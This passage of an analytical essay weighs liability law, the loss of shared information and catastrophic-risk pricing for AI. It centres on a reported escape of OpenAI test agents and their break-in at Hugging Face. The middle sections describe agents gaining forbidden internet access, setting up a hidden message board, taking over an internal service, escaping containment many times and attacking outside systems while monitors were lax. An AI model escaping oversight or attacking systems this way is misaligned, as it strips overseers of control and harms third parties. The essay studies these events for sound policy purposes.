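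*Elmore* therefore gives outsiders the priority that the consumer-welfare standard gives to buyers. *Elmore* is harder to apply to AI than to cars because American courts have traditionally treated a product as a physical object, and they are still deciding when software counts as one. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product-liability claim over a Character.AI chatbot go ahead, but the person who died in that case had been a user.

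The victim must also show a defect. A voice-cloning service that copies voices accurately is working as its maker intended, so a fraud victim would have to argue that the design itself is defective. California law is fairly favorable to victims on this point. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a victim shows that a product's design caused an injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. In the invented market, leaving out the consent check costs outsiders more than it saves, so a firm that did so would struggle to defend its design.

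Hugging Face could not easily bring a product liability claim against OpenAI. Product liability applies to companies that put products on the market, and OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the damage.

### The criminal in the middle

A negligence claim does not depend on a sale. The victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused harm as a result. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand gave a rough test of carelessness. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

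B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the loss if the accident happens. (If the precaution only reduces the risk, the right comparison is with the reduction in expected loss.) A stranger's loss counts as much as a customer's. Negligence law thus comes closer to a total-welfare standard than competition law does, at least when judges decide how much care is reasonable.

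A company whose customer committed a crime usually argues that the criminal caused the harm. Courts used to accept this readily, but now they more often ask whether the crime was one of the dangers that made the company's conduct careless. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around the area. Two teenagers racing after him forced another motorist off the road, and the motorist died. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because the contest made reckless driving foreseeable.

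New York's highest court, by contrast, held in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) that gun makers owed no duty of care to people whom criminals had shot with illegally obtained handguns. The court reasoned that many other people stood between the makers and the shooters, and that the victims had not shown that more careful marketing would have kept the guns from the shooters.

Like a gun maker, an AI company cannot know what most of its customers intend. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can look for signs of misuse and close an account, while a gun maker loses contact with a gun after selling it. British Columbia is relying on this kind of knowledge in a suit over a mass school shooting. It alleges that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

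A duty to act on warning signs would be much narrower than a duty to prevent all misuse. It would largely avoid the objection that ended the Rytr case, that a tool is not illegal just because someone might abuse it. But it would encourage AI companies to monitor their users' conversations more closely, which many innocent users would dislike.

### When nobody gave the order

If a developer's own agents attack someone, the victim does not have to argue about whether an intervening criminal is to blame. In California, a law that took effect in January 2026 also bars anyone who developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

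Hugging Face would still have to show that OpenAI was careless, and OpenAI has published much of the evidence. In late May, one of its teams saw agents getting forbidden internet access. On June 27, an alert led staff to the agents' improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, OpenAI shut down an internal service after discovering that agents had taken it over. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, a day before the agents escaped again.

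OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It already had similar monitors on much of its other work, so extending them to these tests seems like an easy precaution. The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI has improved the monitors with this incident in mind.

OpenAI could reply that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. Testing a model without its usual safeguards also benefits the public, because a company needs to know what a model can do before it can design adequate protection. That would justify removing the safeguards, but it is a weak reason for not watching what the model did.

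Hugging Face might argue that the tests were abnormally dangerous, so that it would not have to prove OpenAI was careless. Under this rule, called strict liability, someone who uses explosives generally has to pay for any damage, however careful they were. But courts are reluctant to apply it to an activity that reasonable care would make safe. Evidence that OpenAI's monitors would have worked well would therefore strengthen a negligence claim but weaken a strict liability claim.

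The federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is of limited use here. It lets victims sue over intrusions that cost them at least $5,000 in a year, but it covers intentional access and rules out claims for negligently designed software. OpenAI meant to run a test and did not intend to enter Hugging Face's systems. The agents got in on purpose, although Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as concluding that the attacker "wasn't trying to break things". It is unclear whether a court would treat an agent's purpose as the purpose of the company that runs it.

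### Losses in money alone

Even a victim who can prove carelessness may recover nothing if the loss is purely financial. In 2015 a gas well near Los Angeles began to leak, and thousands of residents moved out for months. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court accepted that the losses were real but held that the company had no duty to protect the businesses from purely economic harm. The court saw no sensible place to draw a line, because the losses from a large accident spread from shops to their suppliers and then to the suppliers' landlords.

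This rule is particularly hard on victims of AI-assisted fraud. The pensioner lost only money, and strict product liability generally excludes such losses too. A family whose relative died because an attack shut down a hospital would have a much stronger claim, even if the pensioner's loss was easier to foresee.

Hugging Face is somewhere in between. A court might see its compromised servers as damaged property, since it had to rebuild some of them. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a former employee who sent mass emails through Intel's system had not committed a trespass, because the computers had kept working normally. Hugging Face has a stronger case than Intel did, though much of its cost was probably staff time.

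Delangue made public demands of OpenAI instead of going to court. He asked for the full records of what the agents did and for $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. TechSpot explains that the $100 million would be in computing power to build defences. He also told CBS News that companies should have to disclose cyberattacks by their agents. That would help smaller victims, who may never learn whose agents attacked them and so be unable to sue.

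### Europe's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Anyone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation, whether or not they bought or used it, without having to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. When a case is so technical that a defect would be excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume the defect if the victim shows that it is likely.

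Under the directive, if a defect and the act of a third party, such as a criminal, together cause the damage, the company also cannot reduce what it owes the victim because of the third party's role. The victim still has to prove the defect, and a model that follows a criminal's instructions is not necessarily defective. Whether it is depends on how much safety the public is entitled to expect.

The directive covers a limited range of losses:

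| Loss to someone who never used the AI system | Can the directive provide compensation? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury after an attack on a hospital | Yes, if a defect in the system caused it |
| Psychological harm | Yes, if doctors recognise it as damage to health |
| Destroyed family photographs | Yes, since the directive covers data not used for work |
| A pensioner's stolen savings | Probably not, because the loss is purely economic |
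| A company's servers, code or staff time | No |

Hugging Face could not have used the directive, because it is a company and because OpenAI had not put the research model on the market. Models already on the market stay under the old law unless their makers change them substantially. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The pensioner would have to rely on national law, and countries differ a good deal in how they treat purely economic losses.

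### People v. OpenAI

A government can sue on behalf of the public even if no individual victim has a good claim. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* combines claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, an old doctrine about activities that interfere with a community's health, safety or comfort. Neither requires the victims to be customers.

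Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, so the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that the agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases holding health information. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), a press release from the California Attorney General's Office, opens with the principle that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Pigou made a similar argument for taxing activities that impose costs on others.

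Public nuisance law began with problems such as smoke and blocked roads, and it fits OpenAI's tests better than it fits most modern products. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against the drug company Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because the company did not control the drugs after selling them. OpenAI, by contrast, was running the agents on its own computers. California's courts have also gone further than Oklahoma's. In 2017 an appeals court there held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, even though they no longer controlled the paint. The companies eventually agreed to pay $305 million to benefit people, most of whom had never bought lead paint.

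In California, a nuisance is unlawful only if the interference is substantial and unreasonable. Courts judge whether it is unreasonable largely by comparing the gravity of the harm with the social value of the conduct, counting effects on everyone. OpenAI could argue that its tests help protect the public from dangerous models, an argument that a court would probably not consider in an antitrust case. Bonta could answer that the tests would have been nearly as valuable with better monitoring.

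His larger problem may be showing harm to the community. The best-documented attack had one main victim, which recovered, so much of the case depends on what OpenAI's agents might do next. There is precedent for acting on a danger before it causes harm, since some nineteenth-century American courts treated a gunpowder store in a populated area as a nuisance even if it had never exploded. The judge would have to decide whether 80 losses of control, most of them apparently minor or unknown to the public, make OpenAI's research comparable to a gunpowder store.

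Bonta's more conventional argument under the Unfair Competition Law is that OpenAI misled its customers and the public when it promised secure testing and robust monitoring. If he proves this, he can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total at most $200,000, which is almost nothing to OpenAI. But courts have often counted violations by the number of people a misleading statement reached, and OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. Most of the penalty money may therefore depend on what OpenAI told its customers, even though the suit is mainly about danger to outsiders.

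*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices under a court order and give up any profits from the risky ones. An order to change its practices could protect many outsiders from future attacks, but a judge would have to decide what counts as a safe test, and the answer may change within months.

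OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's published reports, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office. OpenAI had also paused some training after the attack. Other labs have identified the problem, but that would be a weak defence against a charge of carelessness. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, and Learned Hand held that an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI has a better argument about the remedy, since an order against one company would leave its rivals free to take the same risks.

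Florida had already tried a similar mix of laws in June, when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT. Its claims include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and consumer protection (PPC Land, 2026). ChatGPT is on sale to the public, so Florida has to deal with arguments about users and control that California can mostly avoid.

### Lost money or property

Four days before California sued, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

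California's attorney general can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without showing a loss. Until 2004, private plaintiffs could also do this on behalf of the public, and some lawyers used this power to extract settlements from small businesses that had harmed none of their clients. Voters then approved Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who have "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. Someone at risk of dying in an AI catastrophe has not yet lost either, and a lawsuit after the catastrophe would be of little use to them.

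A nonprofit may have a way around this. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had spent staff time helping its members respond to an insurer's policy. California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can count such spending as lost money if it was responding to a threat to its mission and not just preparing a lawsuit. Public Citizen and its allies could point to their work to counter dangerous AI, but they would have to tie their spending on it to specific practices by each company, which is harder than showing that they are worried about AI in general.

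The nonprofits would then have to persuade a judge that developing frontier models is itself unfair. California can ask for better containment and monitoring, which would leave most of AI's benefits intact. A halt would also stop the kind of work that led to the PHP repairs, so the nonprofits need to show a far greater danger to justify it. The leaders' warnings are relevant, but they do not establish how likely a catastrophe is or whether a less drastic order would prevent it.

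Hugging Face would more easily meet the lost-money requirement, since it paid to clean up after a real attack. But private plaintiffs cannot recover damages under the Unfair Competition Law. They can obtain an injunction, or the return of money or property that the defendant took from them. Hugging Face might therefore win an order for safer testing and still have to pay for its own repairs.

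## Who answers for damage to the information everyone shares?

Hugging Face at least knows who attacked it and roughly what the repairs cost. When AI damages the information everyone relies on, such as news, research and recorded evidence, people seldom know who caused the damage or what it would cost to repair. Much of it comes from text that benefited whoever published it, rather than from attacks.

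### Cheap to write, slow to check

Suppose a researcher spends $100 on AI to produce a paper that has a one in ten chance of getting into a good conference, and acceptance would be worth $2,000 to the researcher's career. The expected benefit is $200, so it makes sense to submit. Three referees then spend six hours each on the paper. At $50 an hour, their time is worth $900, but most referees are volunteers, so this cost doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. It is an externality, like the smoke from the firewood. When a paper took months to write, few people would have written one for a one in ten chance of acceptance.

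Readers, including peer reviewers, can also no longer use good writing as a rough sign of careful work. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) analysed about two million papers from three preprint servers, where researchers post work before peer review. Sophisticated prose went with a better chance of publication in papers written without AI, but not in AI-assisted ones. Researchers who appeared to have started using AI posted about a third more papers afterwards on one server and over half more on the other two. The increase was largest for those who probably weren't native English speakers, which is a clear benefit.

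### Twice as many papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* forecast 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. In November 2026, STOC's public list contained 1,665. If every paper gets three reviews, that is about 50 reviews for each of the 99 committee members, compared with 24 for a committee of the same size the year before. Members can pass some reviews to outside reviewers, but they are volunteers too.

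The committee mainly worries that AI lets people make progress on important problems they do not understand, so it limited each author to five submissions, ended anonymous submission and made the papers public. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

With the video, a careless submission takes more work, and a referee can check that somebody understands the paper. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow notes that faking such a video with AI would cost too much for now. He also worries that the video will count against people who speak English as a second language, and that the five-paper limit will hurt students whose adviser is on many papers.

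Other outlets have grown as well:

| Outlet | Period | Growth in submissions |
|---|---|---|
| STOC (theory) | 2026 to 2027 | about 108% |
| ITCS (theory) | 2026 to 2027 | 66% |
| SODA (algorithms) | 2026 to 2027 | 50% |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 2026 to 2027 | about 200% |
| arXiv (preprint server) | September 2024 to September 2026 | 96% |

AI almost certainly explains much of this growth, but not all of the growth is pollution. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, observes that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at major conferences. To that extent, referees are spending their time on something valuable. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, points out that even before AI, young researchers were publishing more, in small pieces, because the people who hire them count papers. Authors also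 tend to resubmit rejected papers to the next conference, so the same paper can appear in several of these totals.

Economics has changed less. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, estimates that 25 to 50% of economics working papers contained AI writing by summer 2026. The number of working papers has grown substantially, but he finds a less dramatic change in the data from journals and conferences. He suggests that economists have fewer new questions and less new data than AI researchers, and that they expect to defend their work in front of colleagues. Submission fees may also be part of the explanation, since many economics and finance journals charge a few hundred dollars per submission, while posting a working paper is usually free.

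### Outside the universities

A conference can change its rules when it gets too many papers, but nobody is in charge of the web. The marketing firm Graphite (2025) ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles published between 2020 and May 2025. The share classed as mostly AI-written passed half in November 2024 and then levelled off. Most readers are less affected than that share suggests, because Google was filtering out much of the AI-written text. Graphite also found that humans had written about 86% of the articles that ranked in Google Search.

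AI can also harm shared information by drawing readers away from its sources. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked 900 American adults' browsing for a month. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that did not, and they hardly ever clicked on the sources in the summary. The study was observational, and Google may show summaries mostly for questions with short answers, so part of the gap would probably exist without them. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% in a year, and partly blamed AI summaries. People who get a quick answer are better off, but Wikipedia recruits its editors and donors from its readers, so with fewer visits it may slowly get worse for everyone, including people who never read a summary.

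The evidence on trust is more reassuring. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether politicians can escape a real scandal by calling the story fake. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, politicians won back some support by lying when people had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when people had seen a video of it. These false claims did not reduce general trust in the media. However, the experiments predate cheap, convincing AI video, and the video result is the one most likely to have changed.

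### Data pollution

Years before these studies, Ben-Shahar (2018) wrote *Data Pollution*, an article about personal data rather than AI-written text. Ben-Shahar argued that privacy law focuses on harm to the people whose data a company takes, even though the greater harm often falls on everyone else. For example, the fitness app Strava published a map of its users' workouts that revealed the locations of secret American military bases. The map harmed national security but did not necessarily harm any of those users. Similarly, someone who changes their vote because of a targeted lie may be happy with that vote, but the whole country has to live with the result.

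This would also explain why people say they worry about data collection and then hand over their data for very little. They may be worried about what it does to society but not very worried about what it does to them.

Ben-Shahar argues that private law fails here for the same reasons it failed against factory smoke. Victims cannot trace their loss to one polluter, and courts find the total harm too speculative. Contracts don't help, because the company and its user both benefit from the deal that causes the harm. Paying people for their data would only move money between the two parties who cause the harm together. He prefers the tools of environmental law, namely caps on what companies may collect, a tax on data, and liability for leaks backed by compulsory insurance.

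These tools are harder to use on AI-written text. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whatever produced it, but one AI-written paper may waste a referee's day while another may solve an old problem. A tax on every AI-written page would discourage both. Following Plott's advice to tax the smoke and not the product would mean taxing only the bad pages, and someone would have to decide which pages were bad.

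### No regulatory owner

The European Union has passed several laws on AI and online platforms since Ben-Shahar wrote. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), a report from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that these laws still have the same gap. The report focuses on AI systems that gradually change what large numbers of people see, believe and do, even if each recommendation or answer is lawful.

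The EU's AI Act mainly covers high-risk uses, such as hiring, and bans some manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks to public debate and elections, but sets no threshold at which lawful content must trigger enforcement. Consumer law deals with purchases. Separate authorities supervise products and platforms, and societal risks, in the board's words, "have no single regulatory owner". The board compares this to early chemicals regulation, when the EU dealt with one substance at a time and paid too little attention to people's total exposure.

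The board makes a good case that the gap exists, but is less convincing about the kind of harm that falls into it. It says the influence of these systems on behaviour is not an externality, because it is an inherent feature of certain business models. But an inherent feature can still be an externality, as smoke from a wood fire is. The label matters because the board describes the risks as the accumulated exposure of users, which leaves out people who avoid both chatbots and social media but still live under the government that everyone else elects.

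The size of the harm is also hard to show. The board cites a 2012 study in which Facebook showed about 60 million users a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. The message made people about 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote. This beneficial effect added many votes, but detecting it took an enormous experiment and public voting records. The board accepts that researchers still disagree about the size of effects such as filter bubbles, in which people see mostly views they already hold. It wants regulators to apply existing laws to these risks, with more access to companies' data, and does not propose new legislation.

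### Could consumer law help?

The FTC can treat a small harm to many people as a substantial injury, which may make American consumer law seem better suited to the problem. If sorting through AI-written filler took each of 250 million American adults a minute a day, and their time is valued at $20 an hour, each person would lose about $120 a year and the country would lose $30 billion. At ten seconds a day, the total would be only $5 billion, and if AI saves the same people more time than it wastes, there may be no net harm. The studies above don't show which of these cases is closest to the truth.

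The agency would also need someone to sue. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant. Removing any one paper from STOC's list would reduce the referees' work by less than a tenth of 1%, so every author could truthfully say that the committee would have been overworked anyway. An AI company accounts for a larger share, but it could blame its rivals and the authors who chose to submit.

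Courts have sometimes let people recover damages without identifying which company harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiffs were women who had developed tumours because their mothers took a drug called DES during pregnancy. California's Supreme Court let them recover from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's share of the market. This approach would be harder to apply to AI. A tired peer reviewer has no injury comparable to the women's medical diagnosis, and AI companies' products differ a good deal in how often they produce worthless material, whereas the DES pills were all made to the same formula.

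Consumer law works much better against particular lies than against damage to the information everyone shares. The FTC has banned fake reviews, including AI-written ones, since 2024. Its proposed statement on distorted AI answers is also about users being misled, not about the quality of what everyone else reads.

Competition law can sometimes address the problem when it costs a business money. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google had broken competition rules by using publishers' work in its AI summaries without appropriate payment. Publishers deal with Google and can measure their lost visits. If they win, readers may benefit from better-funded journalism, but the case does not depend on what readers lost.

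### Who decides what is rubbish?

Any law that punished people for polluting shared information would need an official to decide what counts as pollution. The official might well start by punishing fake medical advice and later punish criticism of the government. Even an honest official would make mistakes, because new ideas often look wrong at first. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal, and rejected the idea that false statements lose constitutional protection merely because they are false. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election material. The Swedish board also mentions freedom of expression as one reason the gap in EU law persists.

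This objection is strong against letting governments judge the quality of information but weak against what STOC did, because judging papers is the purpose of a conference and an author whom STOC rejects can publish elsewhere. Governments also have more freedom to regulate the volume of speech than its content. In *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949), the Supreme Court let a city ban loud sound trucks from its streets, whatever message they broadcast.

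### Labels, limits and fees

Requiring authors to label their use of AI seems like the mildest remedy. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) calls for journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed statements of how authors used AI. But *What is the points of AI-disclosure?* (Gasarch, 2026) asks how anyone should use the information. If a disclosure cannot hurt a paper's chances of acceptance, it is not clear why a referee needs it, and if it can, authors have a reason to lie. NeurIPS (2026), another large AI conference, found it could not rely on authors' declarations in one of its tracks and began to audit the origins of papers that showed heavy AI use.

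The EU's AI Act requires labels on some AI-made material, including text on matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for. The Swedish board adds that a label does nothing to stop misleading material from spreading. Labeling genuine material may be more useful, because forgers have every reason to remove a label that says "fake". A news photographer whose camera signs each picture with a digital code would want to keep the signature.

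Limits on how many papers people can submit do not depend on their honesty. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, which led to almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and moderators. In October it began limiting each person to two submissions a month. It still received about 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been higher without the limit, but the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper and not to every author, so large teams can take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted. STOC may have added to arXiv's work by requiring authors to post their papers there.

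Limits also stop good work. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is fitting the pace of science to its volunteers' available time, and that even rejected papers count towards an author's limit. A cruder limit can be worse. Cohen (2026) explains that SocArXiv, a social science preprint server, turned away most papers about AI, however good they were, for about three months to relieve its moderators.

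ICLR has a more precise rule, which limits submissions from authors who do not supply a reviewer. In the previous year, ICLR rejected a quarter of papers from such authors without a full review. It accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee, although many were excellent. Authors who want to submit more can help with the reviewing, so the rule works like a submission fee, with labour in place of money.

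A refundable deposit would go further. If the researcher with the $100 paper had to deposit $200, refunded only if the conference accepted the paper, the expected gain of $100 would become an expected loss of $80. An author with an even chance of acceptance would still expect to gain $800. Referees would judge papers as they do now, and no official would be involved. But $200 is a lot for a student in a poor country, so the conference would need to offer waivers. The deposit would also have to rise as AI got cheaper. If the paper cost $5 to produce, the researcher would again expect a gain, of $15.

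AI might also make checking easier. STOC made its submissions public partly so that reviewers could use AI on them without breaching confidentiality, and Feige expects AI to make reviewing faster and better. If checking became as easy as writing, much of the problem would disappear, although people would still have limited time to read the work that passed.

The owner of a useful source on the open web can charge the companies that copy it. The Wikimedia Foundation, for example, already sells AI companies fast, reliable access to Wikipedia, which anyone can still read for free. The money helps keep the encyclopedia running, but it cannot replace the volunteers who write it.

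## How should a small chance of catastrophe be counted, and what does precaution require?

Damage to shared information harms most people a little every day. In most years there would be no AI catastrophe, but a single one could kill a large part of the world's population. To weigh this tail risk (a small chance of a very large loss) against the benefits of an AI model, a regulator has to put a value on it.

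### A dollar and a quarter each

Suppose a new model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 100 million people, perhaps because someone uses it to design a virus. That is one in 80 of the world's eight billion people, so each person's risk is 1 in 8 million a year. This averages 1,000 deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody would die.

Economists price small risks with the "value of a statistical life". If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of dying at work, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. American agencies use about $10 million or more, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). At $10 million, an annual risk of 1 in 8 million is valued at $1.25 per person, or $10 billion for the whole world. People in poor countries can afford to pay less for safety,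 so using a separate figure for each country would give a lower total. Using a single figure treats a death in Malawi as no less bad than a death in Norway.

If one billion people use the model, they bear $1.25 billion of the expected loss and non-users bear the other $8.75 billion. A consumer-welfare test misses even the users' share, because demand does not reflect it either. If every subscription adds equally to the danger, one more adds $10 of expected harm, of which the subscriber bears about a billionth of a dollar. Someone who cancels loses the whole service and remains almost exactly as exposed as before. Even well-informed, frightened customers therefore have no selfish reason to pay less for the model.

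A model with an expected loss of $10 billion may still be worth releasing, because its benefits might be much larger. But a loss that size can justify a lot of safety work. A safeguard that cost $100 million a year and halved the chance of catastrophe would be worth $5 billion a year to the public.

### Half a trillion dollars is not enough

The developer would have much less reason to buy that safeguard, even if the law made it fully liable. At $10 million a life, 100 million deaths are a loss of $1,000 trillion, more than eight times what the world produces in a year. A firm with $500 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is $5 million a year, or 0.05% of the expected harm. The safeguard would cost $100 million and reduce that liability by $2.5 million. Even this estimate assumes that the courts would still be working and that the victims could prove their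 case.

Shavell (1986), in *The judgment proof problem*, analysed this situation for ordinary accidents. A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause takes too little care and is too willing to take up dangerous activities. It also has little reason to insure. If someone with $30,000 might do $100,000 of damage, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the person would not otherwise bear.

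The law can require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds drawbacks in both. An asset requirement keeps out some small firms whose work would be worth the risk. Compulsory insurance makes firms more careful if the insurer can see how careful they are and set premiums accordingly, but less careful if it can't, because the insurer pays for the harm.

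In any case, insurers could not cover a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) assumes that they could feasibly cover all or most of a loss of about $20 billion. In the example, a fair premium for $20 billion of cover against the catastrophe would be only $200,000 a year, so an insurer that spent much inspecting the developer would lose money. Insurance would be more useful for smaller, more likely accidents, especially at start-ups that could not pay $20 billion themselves.

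The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed a similar problem in nuclear power. It requires American reactor operators to carry insurance and to contribute after a serious accident at any other operator's plant, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes an arrangement like this for frontier models. The developer alone would be liable for a catastrophic accident, up to a cap, even if it had not been careless. The cap makes the risk insurable, and if it is set well above what the firm could otherwise pay, it improves on the current position. Victims would still bear everything above the cap, which in the example is nearly all of the harm.

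*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a fee based on its risk, which the government would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. The developer in the example would owe $10 billion a year, and would save $5 billion by installing the $100 million safeguard. The fee works like a Pigouvian tax on expected harm, and the government collects it before any catastrophe happens. But the fee is only as accurate as the experts' estimates, and a developer facing a $10 billion bill would dispute them.

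### Expensive near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would rather have courts account for a small chance of catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes extra damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe. Suppose a company's AI agents escape, do $100 million of damage and are then stopped. A court would award the $100 million and add punitive damages for the much larger disaster that the same failure might have caused.

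If such a near miss has a 10% chance each year, punitive damages of $100 billion would make the company face the full $10 billion of expected annual harm. If the chance is only 1%, the damages would have to be $1 trillion, which is more than the company has. For a firm with $500 billion, Weil's method gives the full incentive only if near misses have at least a 2% chance each year.

Weil agrees that the scheme would not work very well if AI companies expected warning shots to be rare. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also accepts that companies might eliminate the warning shots and do little about the catastrophe. A developer could, for example, train its agents to avoid the kinds of small accident that get it sued. Weil would therefore set the highest damages where preventing the small accident would also do the most to prevent the large one.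 That is sensible in principle, but a jury would have to judge how much preventing one helps prevent the other, and AI researchers do not agree on that.

This use of punitive damages also raises constitutional problems. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* objects that it has no precedent and may violate the right to due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and $100 billion is 1,000 times $100 million. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not punish a company for injuring "strangers to the litigation". Most of the people Weil wants to protect are such strangers, and in a near miss they have not been injured. A statute with a fixed formula would give companies fairer warning than a jury's verdict, but it might not satisfy the Court.

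Heavy liability can also drive out useful products, including implants and vaccines that would have protected people. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that by the 1980s American makers of vaccines and aircraft, day-care providers and town governments were struggling to get insurance, because nobody could predict what courts would award. Gans (2024) cites research finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after it appeared that product liability might be extended.

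Critics such as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think liability should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. It also lets the company, which usually knows its systems best, choose its own precautions. By February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil's framework combined punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. The insurance would make it easier for companies to pay damages for near misses, but the court would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, as a regulator would.

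### When the worst cases outweigh the rest

A real model could cause disasters of many sizes. Suppose the model in the example also has a 1 in 1 million chance each year of killing everyone. This is a tenth as likely as the first disaster, but it adds 8,000 expected deaths and $80 billion a year. An analyst who ignored it because it was unlikely would leave out eight-ninths of the total.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked what happens when this pattern continues without end. If a loss ten times as large is always a hundred times less likely, each step adds a tenth as much to the expected loss as the last, and the sum stays finite. If it is only ten times less likely, each step adds the same amount, and the sum grows without limit. Statisticians say a distribution whose probabilities fall this slowly has a fat tail.

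Weitzman argued that ignorance can create fat tails. Scientists can't know how rare an extreme outcome is without knowing how much outcomes vary, and a short record leaves that uncertain. Allowing for greater variation than the record suggests raises the estimated probability of extreme outcomes. Weitzman combined this with the standard economic assumption that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer someone is. In a common version, the hurt grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions make the expected loss infinite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem because it leaves cost-benefit analysis unable to give a sensible answer.

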